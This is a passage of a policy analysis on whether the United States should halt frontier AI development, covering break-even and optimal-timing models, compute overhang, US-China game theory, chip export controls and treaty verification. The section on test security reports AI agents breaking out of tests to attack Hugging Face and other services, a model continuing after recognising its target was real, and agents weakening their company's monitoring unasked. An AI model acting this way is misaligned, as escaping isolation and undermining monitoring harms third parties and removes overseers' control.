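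### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and a halt delayed it by one year. Then 60 million people would die during the delay whom AI would have saved. Counting only people alive today, the halt would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction, which would kill all 8 billion, by more than 0.75 percentage points.

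The break-even point is the yearly death rate multiplied by the years of delay and by the share of deaths that AI would have prevented. The table shows the break-even point for different values of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk at which the halt breaks even |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, AI would have prevented every death | 0.75 points |
| One-year delay, AI would have prevented one death in ten | 0.075 points |
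| Three-year delay, every death | 2.25 points |
| Three-year delay, one death in ten | 0.225 points |
| One-year delay, every death, also counting 12 billion people born over the next century | 0.3 points |

A halt that delayed AI by two years and lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 8% would therefore pass the test, even if AI would have prevented every death. It would fail if it delayed AI by three years. Slow clinical trials do not change this much, because developing a treatment a year later still gets it to patients a year later.

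In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects Russell's comparison with Russian roulette and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

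That sum compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, so it says little about a temporary halt. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The best delay in his basic model is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The table gives some results.

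| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. If the work goes quickly, researchers soon finish most of it, so the wait can be short. If it barely progresses, people die during the wait and the survivors are little safer.

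These delays depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. His figure matches the average of 40 years that people have left to live. But most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so his figure overstates how many would die during a short delay. With 0.75% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. That is probably somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. Even so, Bostrom's method can support a halt of several years at a level of risk that many supporters of a halt consider realistic.

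The larger dispute is about what Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that it counts only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on very slim hopes of immortality.

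Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view without claiming it was correct, and that governments already give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. He also says in the paper that his results alone do not support any particular policy. Some of the calculation's omissions weigh against a halt. It ignores the suffering that AI might relieve, other catastrophes that AI might help prevent, and the possibility that a badly designed halt would increase the risk.

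Some of this work also strengthens the case for regulation. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If so, executives who consider only their own lives would launch earlier than the public should want.

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk of extinction, so nobody can show that a particular halt would reach its break-even point.

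### Whether superintelligence is near

A halt would add little safety if superintelligence were decades away. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text. In his view, they lack lasting memory, an adequate model of the physical world and the ability to plan reliably. If he is right, companies will need a different method, and nobody knows when researchers will find one.

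Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around it and test it where mistakes could do serious harm. Even excellent plans written by an AI would take time to carry out, because they would depend on experiments, factories and people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can build AI, since restrictions could leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

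Some evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. Even the best models struggled with parts of Scale AI's test of AI research skills. But the attack on Hugging Face counts against the view that human institutions will set the pace, because the agents acted without an organisation first adopting them. Language models have also become much better at programming and hacking since LeCun began making his argument, although this does not show that they can master tasks in the physical world.

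If the sceptics are right, they have a much stronger objection to the pause than to the permanent ban. A ban on superintelligence would do little harm for decades if no company could build it, provided that the definition did not cover ordinary products. A pause on every model above 10²⁵ operations would do harm immediately. Bostrom also warns that people who saw no point in an early pause would be less willing to accept a later one that they needed.

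Scepticism about how capable AI will become also weakens the argument that a pause would forgo cures. An AI too limited to threaten humanity probably could not abolish ageing either. Sceptics therefore have to base their case against a pause on ordinary gains, such as better software and faster drug discovery, rather than on saving 60 million lives a year.

### Whether the incidents show only poor test security

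Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins began with internet connections that should have been closed, so a critic could reasonably blame the companies' carelessness with powerful tools rather than uncontrollable AI. The remedy would then be to have someone outside the company confirm that each test is offline, monitor the agents while they work, and penalise developers that skip these steps, none of which requires a halt.

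That explanation fits Meta's case and much of Anthropic's. It is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents found their own way out and, as MeriTalk reports, reached four public services besides Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour is also difficult to explain this way, because the model continued after recognising that its target was real. A closed connection would have prevented the break-in but not changed the model's willingness to continue. In October, OpenAI's agents also weakened the company's monitoring during routine internal work, when nobody had asked them to hack anything.

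Poor security is not especially reassuring, because isolation is one of the main ways people control AI agents, and the companies that failed to contain these models would also have to contain stronger ones. Still, the incidents support mandatory test security more directly than they support a halt. The evidence for a halt would be stronger if agents kept breaking out of tests whose isolation an outside expert had checked.

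### Safety research without new models

If a law stopped companies from building better models, safety researchers might spend the halt working on systems too different from future dangerous ones. Amodei illustrates this problem with his comparison to bacteria.

Bostrom uses a similar argument to recommend a late pause. He expects safety research to progress moderately until AGI exists and then to receive a "windfall", because researchers could examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year after that, and then roughly at its earlier pace for several years. A pause would therefore achieve most just after a company had built AGI and before it deployed the system widely, so Bostrom recommends reaching that point quickly and then slowing down.

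Pausing only after AGI exists assumes that a company can safely keep a dangerous system while studying it. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released, so such a pause might come too late. The companies would also have to stop when continuing would be most profitable. If Congress prefers a late pause, it would have to pass the law in advance.

Researchers would also have enough to study for some time, since much of the behaviour of today's models is still unexplained. How much they learned would depend on what companies did with the computing power that the halt freed. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate if the developer uses all its computing power to serve customers, and at 2.16 times its usual rate if the developer moves the power it was using for capability research to safety research. Those rates are assumptions, but companies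 would face that choice under a statute that only banned training, and they earn their money from customers rather than from safety research. Congress could require them to reserve a share of computing power for safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests 25% as an example.

### The overhang

An overhang is a stock of chips and better methods that builds up while companies may not use it for large training runs. Opponents of a halt fear that capability would jump when the halt ended. The argument has four steps:

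1. The capability of a new model depends on how much computing power its developer uses and how efficient the training methods are.
2. A ban on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips, or researchers from improving methods through small experiments.
3. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and efficiency triples each year. After a two-year halt, the developer has 16 times the computing power and methods that are 9 times as efficient. Its first new training run could be worth 144 times its last one.
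4. Without the halt, the developer might have covered the same distance in four steps of about 3.5 times each. People could have found and fixed problems after every step.

On these assumptions, a developer that never stopped would also have reached the 144-fold increase after two years. The objection therefore depends on a sudden rise being more dangerous than a gradual one to the same level.

Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which grows with time, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance and not its speed. On this view, a single jump is no worse than several small steps of the same total size. The jump is worse, however, if people need the intermediate models to learn how to handle the final one. They probably do to some extent, since developers learned about weaknesses in their own defences from the incidents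 of 2026.

Three further conditions must hold. Companies would have to keep buying chips they could not use for training, which is plausible because they also need chips to serve customers. Small experiments would have to keep producing methods that work at large scale. And the law would have to let developers use the whole surplus at once. A regulator could instead release the overhang in stages by approving only training runs a few times larger than the last. The federal charters in the Sanders and Casar bill could allow this if the new department wrote suitable rules.

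A wider halt would change the size of the overhang. The table uses the same illustrative growth rates over two years and assumes that each restriction works perfectly.

| What the law stops | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 16x | 9x | 144x |
| Large training runs and growth in computing power | None | 9x | 9x |
| Large training runs and research into better methods | 16x | None | 16x |
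| All three | None | None | None |

Banning new data centres would not achieve the full reduction in the second row, because manufacturers could store chips or sell them abroad. Companies would still need time to build data centres for the stored chips after the ban ended. Stopping chip production would be more effective because no stockpile would build up. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez called their data-centre moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. On its own, the moratorium would not produce this kind of jump, because training could continue. Combined with a pause on training, it would remove much of the hardware surplus.

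If the law limited only computing power, AI methods would still improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, argues that limiting only computing power or only methods would let capabilities improve through the other. The proposal would therefore restrict some AI research as well as computing power, and the research restrictions would face serious free-speech objections in the United States.

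In Gan's model, a developer that waited a year would have four times as much computing power. It could then repeat its original development path with one eighth of its total instead of one half, and spend much of the difference on safety research. But a company or country that broke the rules would benefit from the same growth in computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that the time a rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than 6 after two years. An overhang may therefore do more to weaken a long halt than to cause explosive progress when it ends.

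### Power for regulators and established companies

Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* agrees that advanced AI could be dangerous but objects to giving Washington so much control over it. The column cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in fiscal 2025 as a reason to doubt the government's competence, though it admits that such comparisons don't prove an AI regulator would fail.

Its concern about politicisation is more persuasive. A president could pressure the department to approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. If the military were exempt from the halt, AI research could also move into secret programmes with less outside oversight. Bostrom lists this among the risks of a pause, along with a slide towards totalitarian government if the enforcement system became powerful enough.

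Supporters of a halt can reply that a few executives already make these decisions with even less accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a company can challenge a department in court. The objection is also stronger against the licensing system that would follow the halt than against the halt itself. While all large training runs were illegal, the regulator would have no approvals to trade for favours. It would gain that power when companies began applying for permission to resume.

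A halt could entrench established companies more directly than licensing does. If companies could keep selling their existing frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic would face no new competitor above the threshold until the halt ended. Many companies can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the law would exclude some plausible challengers. More efficient training would gradually help those challengers, but the established companies could use the same methods and would keep their customers and revenue in the meantime. The longer the halt lasted, the more Congress would need other ways to protect competition, such as limits on the leading companies' prices.

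### Whether a temporary halt would end

Temporary bans can last for decades. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the ban was still in force in 2025. A pause that ended only when experts agreed AI was safe could last as long, because people who wanted it to continue could always ask for more evidence.

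Bostrom describes how a temporary ban could become permanent even if everyone intended to lift it eventually. Officials might decide each year that waiting a little longer was prudent. They would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have less to lose from another year's delay than patients who needed a cure. He also thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence unacceptable, and the campaign to freeze AI needs a mass movement to win.

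Other research pauses have ended. Scientists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the following year to discuss safeguards, and resumed under federal guidelines in 1976. In October 2014, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017, after adopting a new review process. In both cases, researchers wanted to resume and officials could end the pause by issuing rules. The Sanders and Casar pause has a similar condition, although requiring a fully staffed department could delay its end.

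The AI industry would also push much harder to end the halt than the builders of nuclear plants did in California. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would lobby Congress throughout, and if the halt had an expiry date, its supporters would have to win a new vote to extend it. A permanent halt is more plausible if it covers the whole world, because no country would then gain an advantage by continuing the research. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and expects the risk of it to be greatest under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. An American halt would probably face pressure to end early, because every advance abroad would give its opponents another reason to lift it.

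## What a halt in one country would do to its lead over rivals

An American statute would not bind developers in China, and many people in Washington consider that reason enough to reject a halt. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators argued about this on 30 September 2026. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, who wanted companies to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since limits that China did not share could put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would go without limits. He asked why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled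 economy.

Ernst's side of the argument rests on the fear that the first country to build far more capable AI could dominate the others. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that only nuclear weapons might offer a comparable military advantage. Amodei shares this fear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that American companies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

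Bauschard objects that the argument leaves out the steps between a better model and military domination. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and China is strong in manufacturing. This is a good objection to the drone example but a weaker one for hacking, where software can do the damage by itself.

### When each side would stop

Game theory can show what Ernst's prediction depends on. Suppose the United States and China can each stop or race, and each scores the outcome from 0 to 10. A country that races alone and keeps control of its AI scores 10, while the country that stopped scores 2. If both race and keep control, each scores 5. If both stop, each scores 8, because they keep today's AI and balance of power. But if either races, there is a probability *p* that people lose control of the AI, and then both countries score 0. These scores are illustrative.

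If *p* is 10%, every outcome that involves racing loses a tenth of its value. The table gives the American score first and the Chinese score second.

| 10% risk of losing control | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 8, 8 | 1.8, 9 |
| United States races | 9, 1.8 | 4.5, 4.5 |

A halt by one country would only make that country worse off, because the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. If China stops, the United States gets a payoff of 9 by racing and 8 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 4.5 by racing and 1.8 by stopping. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4.5, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both stopped.

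Now suppose that both governments put the risk at 30%.

| 30% risk of losing control | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 8, 8 | 1.4, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 1.4 | 3.5, 3.5 |

Racing alone now scores 7, less than the 8 from stopping together. This makes it an assurance game, in which each country would rather stop if the other stops but would still race if the other races. On these numbers, the United States should stop if it is at least 68% sure that China will too. If the risk were 50%, it would need to be only one-third sure.

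The prisoner's dilemma turns into the assurance game at a risk of 20%. This happens when the risk, *p*, exceeds 1 − *R*/*T*, where *T* is the value of winning alone and *R* is the value of a joint stop. Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance of things going very badly would be just enough, although it covers more than loss of control. If Bauschard is right to doubt the value of a lead, and winning alone is worth only 8.5, a 6% risk is enough.

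Both governments have to believe in the danger, though. If Washington put the risk at 30% and Beijing put it at 10%, Beijing would race regardless, and Washington's best response would be to race too. On these numbers, persuading Congress that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to make a one-country halt attractive.

The tables also leave out any danger that a second racer adds. Aschenbrenner himself thinks a tight race is the most dangerous situation, because each side abandons caution for fear of the other. If the risk rose from 30% with one racer to more than 72% with two, the United States would do better to stop even while China raced, though that is a large increase to assume. Yudkowsky and Soares think any superintelligence would kill everyone. On that view, stopping one country achieves little, which is why they want an international halt.

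### How large the lead is

Researchers usually measure the lead by counting the months from when an American model first reaches some level of performance to when a Chinese model matches it. The research group Epoch AI puts the average delay at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. That figure uses public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

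| Estimate | American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026, as reported by WPXI | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | American and Chinese models, with no test named |
| Epoch AI, as reported by ChinaTalk | About 7 months on average | General capability, by public release date |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | The same, with an allowance for unreleased models |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Scores on dozens of tests |
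| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Open-weight models |

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best are Chinese, but American companies release some too, so the four-month figure isn't strictly a measure of China. The words "rarely more than" make Amodei's range an upper limit rather than an average of nine months, and it is compatible with every other row.

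A lead on difficult tests can also matter little in ordinary use. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Fortune report that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks one company tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. The American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks, which matter most for automating AI research.

Officials describe the lead to suit the argument they are making. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially" in a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, while Sacks used a similar lead as proof that there was no time to spare. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could then become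 a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Amodei wants to use the lead for safety, but he also wants it to be as large as possible and doesn't say how large would be enough.

### How long a halt could last

If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months. If American developers instead continued at a fraction *f* of their old speed, a lead of *L* months would last *L* / (1 − *f*) months, so at half speed the seven-month lead would last 14 months. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could easily last more than a year, which is longer than almost every estimate of the lead in the table.

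Chinese developers may not be able to keep up their pace without American models to learn from. ChinaTalk calls following the leader in this way "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can distil American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. They can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data for much less once it is a few months old.

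The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk thinks the other forms of drafting help too, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all.

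The table shows how long a complete American halt could last before China caught up, depending on how much China's pace slowed. The slowdowns shown are illustrative.

| Lead at the start | China keeps its pace | China slows to three quarters | China slows to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.3 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.3 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

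Chinese developers would probably not slow down immediately, because they could keep learning from American models already available. They would run out of things to copy only as they caught up. Copying therefore helps a rival catch up much more than pull ahead, and a halt that lasted slightly too long might leave the two countries roughly equal for a while. American companies would still have far more chips, so they could regain ground once the halt ended, but only through the kind of sudden jump in capability that opponents of a halt fear.

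ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would threaten the American lead less than many people think, and that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China. However, it examined milder measures than a halt, such as companies giving up some of their computing power. If having sixteen times as much computing power adds 13 months to the lead, each of those four doublings adds a little over three months. A law that halved American developers' computing power would therefore shorten the lead once, by about three months.

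In the other scenario, companies wait an extra six months before releasing each model. Chinese developers would then have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the lead might not shrink. But this would not slow development inside the companies, where most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. A complete halt would reduce the lead much more, by a month for every month it lasted.

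### Chips and the Nvidia hearings

If Chinese developers quadrupled their computing power while the American total stayed the same, the American advantage would fall from 16 times to 4 times. By the same arithmetic, a fourfold advantage would give the United States a lead of 6.5 months. Distillation could cancel all of it, leaving no lead to use up during a halt. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap.

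Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long disagreed. In December 2025 he said that export restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD also argue that tighter controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Both companies profit from selling to China. Beijing seems to want its own industry anyway, because it has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips even though Trump was willing to sell them, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

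A year later, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's restricted chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road", among the customers of its customers' customers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

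Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Huang said the computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia from inspecting some of the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (2026) recounts that five months later, Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He told the senators he had learned of the listing only "sometime later". He also admitted he had not told Nvidia's board about a relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

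Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is investigating. But the testimony shows that the controls depended heavily on a seller inspecting its own customers, who could refuse. Huang said Nvidia would now require customers to run chip-tracking software, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Teter told House members that he was not in charge of export compliance, although Huang had said he was responsible for it.

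The hearings did not establish how many chips reached China, so nobody can use them to calculate how much smuggling has narrowed the lead. Enforcement also has gaps that involve no smuggling. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The estimate that American developers have 16 times as much computing power already counts the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, so cutting off those rentals would widen the lead.

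Congress is considering several bills to tighten controls on chip exports, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which both have bipartisan support. Lawmakers want to act before the end of 2026. A similar effort failed in late 2025, when Congress dropped limits on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, blamed lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China can retaliate against the controls by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need, which makes any president cautious about enforcement.

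A halt would put more strain on export controls. If American companies could no longer use new chips for large training runs, they might buy fewer, and chipmakers would have a stronger reason to look for customers abroad. Congress would be wise to tighten export enforcement before a halt began.

### Copied, stolen and released models

Preventing distillation during a halt would move China towards the slower columns of the table. American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting answers for training. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%, but the company expects them to find ways around it. Hiding the reasoning works less well for programming, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the commands it runs. In September, three American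 security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Theft of model weights would be much worse than distillation. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would immediately have all of its abilities, including any that help with AI research. Normally the stolen model would fall behind within months as the American developer built better ones. During a halt it would remain as good as any American model, so a single theft could erase the lead for the rest of the halt. But a halt would also give companies time to improve their security, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for delaying its next model by six weeks.

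An American company that published the weights of a frontier model would give away the country's lead. A halt meant to preserve that lead would therefore have to restrict the release of existing models as well as the training of new ones, although a ban on posting weights could raise First Amendment problems. Most Chinese companies release their best models openly, so Americans could download the ones built during the halt, unless the law forbade it or Beijing told its companies to stop publishing. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, argues that slowing American developers would probably slow these open models too, because their developers rely partly on American progress.

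### What Beijing might do

Gallego was right that China regulates AI strictly, but the strict rules apply mostly to services offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the chatbot's answers must respect "core socialist values". The rules exempt research and development that does not serve the public, so a Chinese company can train a much more capable model without falling under them, as long as it keeps the model in-house. Beijing could suppress rogue agents at home, as Gallego expects, and still refuse to pause, as Ernst expects.

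Chinese officials have at least considered loss of control. In 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that mentions the risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize power from humans. The framework is guidance and does not limit training. It also does not show how likely Chinese policymakers think loss of control is, and the payoff tables depend on that estimate.

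It is also unclear whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two, spends about a decade catching up in chips, and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 fits this description, since its main targets concern how widely the economy uses AI. But a month later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke publicly of building artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his company's goal. Even if Beijing is content to follow now, it might change its mind if an American halt left Chinese companies in front.

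Officials in Beijing who did not expect superintelligence would see little danger in continuing their research, but also less to gain from building it first. They might carry on much as before, neither joining a halt nor rushing to exploit it.

Their public statements do not settle the question. When Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper was objecting to Amodei's plans to contain China, including the chip controls that he thinks would let the United States slow down without losing its lead. These measures also make Beijing less likely to trust an American offer to slow down, which is a problem for his approach.

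A very large American lead could be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An American halt would give Beijing less reason to do so. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic took the opposite view, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that the decisive period would be over by 2028. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replied that the paper had simply assumed this period would be so short. If the competition lasts for decades, losing a seven-month lead would matter much less.

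### Whether companies and researchers would leave

To escape an American halt, a company would have to train its models abroad. According to Kumari, Fortune cites a White House report that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. Data centres take years to build, and a new one abroad would need chips that Washington can refuse to export. In the short term, a company would more likely use data centres it already owned or rented in other countries.

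A halt could also cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but Congress would have to write that into the law. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Without such a provision, an American company might be able to continue its research through a subsidiary in London or Abu Dhabi. The limits on hardware exports in Sanders' data-centre moratorium would make this harder.

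Researchers can move more easily than data centres, but few seem to have left for China so far. Qian cites figures showing that of 100 "Chinese-origin" researchers (which often means born or educated in China) working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian concludes that emigration would not matter much during a slowdown.

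Those figures describe a period when America had the most interesting work as well as the best pay. A halt would take away the work, and researchers who wanted to build frontier models would have to go abroad or wait. Many would probably choose Britain, Canada or France over China. That would worry Congress less, but it could still create a new competitor outside the halt. Congress could restrict what Americans do for foreign developers. Since 2022, export rules have limited the help Americans may give to advanced chip production in China. Extending such limits to AI research in friendly countries would be harder to justify and enforce.

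Stem-cell research offers a modest precedent. In 2001, while Washington was debating limits on federal funding for human embryo research, Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in England. His move attracted a lot of attention, but most American stem-cell scientists stayed, and they could still use private or state money. An AI halt with criminal penalties would leave researchers no such alternative. Few would emigrate over a six-month pause, but a halt of several years would give other governments time to recruit them and build the data centres they needed.

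## Whether an international halt could be agreed and verified

If the United States and China would each stop only when fairly sure the other had stopped, an international halt depends on how well they could check on each other. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a halt with President Xi Jinping. Trump rejects international regulation of AI, although he and Xi agreed in September 2026 that their governments would discuss its risks.

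### What inspectors would have to count

A government could break a halt by misusing data centres that other countries know about, or by building ones they don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. In both cases, though, inspectors would start with the chips, because anyone can copy and hide training methods, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

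Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. But this register would miss every chip already sold. Governments would have to trace those through sales records, and Nvidia's trouble with Megaspeed shows how quickly a seller can lose track of its chips. China also makes some AI chips, so it would have to let inspectors into its factories.

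Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre that is training a new model can look much like one that is serving customers with an old one. One solution is for the operator to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. Over 100 days they provide a million chip-days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, would take about 116,000 chip-days, or 12% of the total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 88% of the chips' time. A stricter limit is harder to verify, because ruling out a run of 10²⁴ operations would mean accounting for almost 99%.

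Inspectors could check these accounts by repeating a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both governments trusted, but somebody would have to build those computers first. Alternatively, they could limit how much data passes between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange large updates constantly, while chips answering customers' questions exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart think such a limit would need only physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, and that inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit would work less well against reinforcement learning, because producing attempts at a task requires less communication.

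### Which methods are ready

The table combines the estimates in these three works. They date from 2024 and 2025, so some of the development time has already passed.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Possible immediately | The host country has to let inspectors in |
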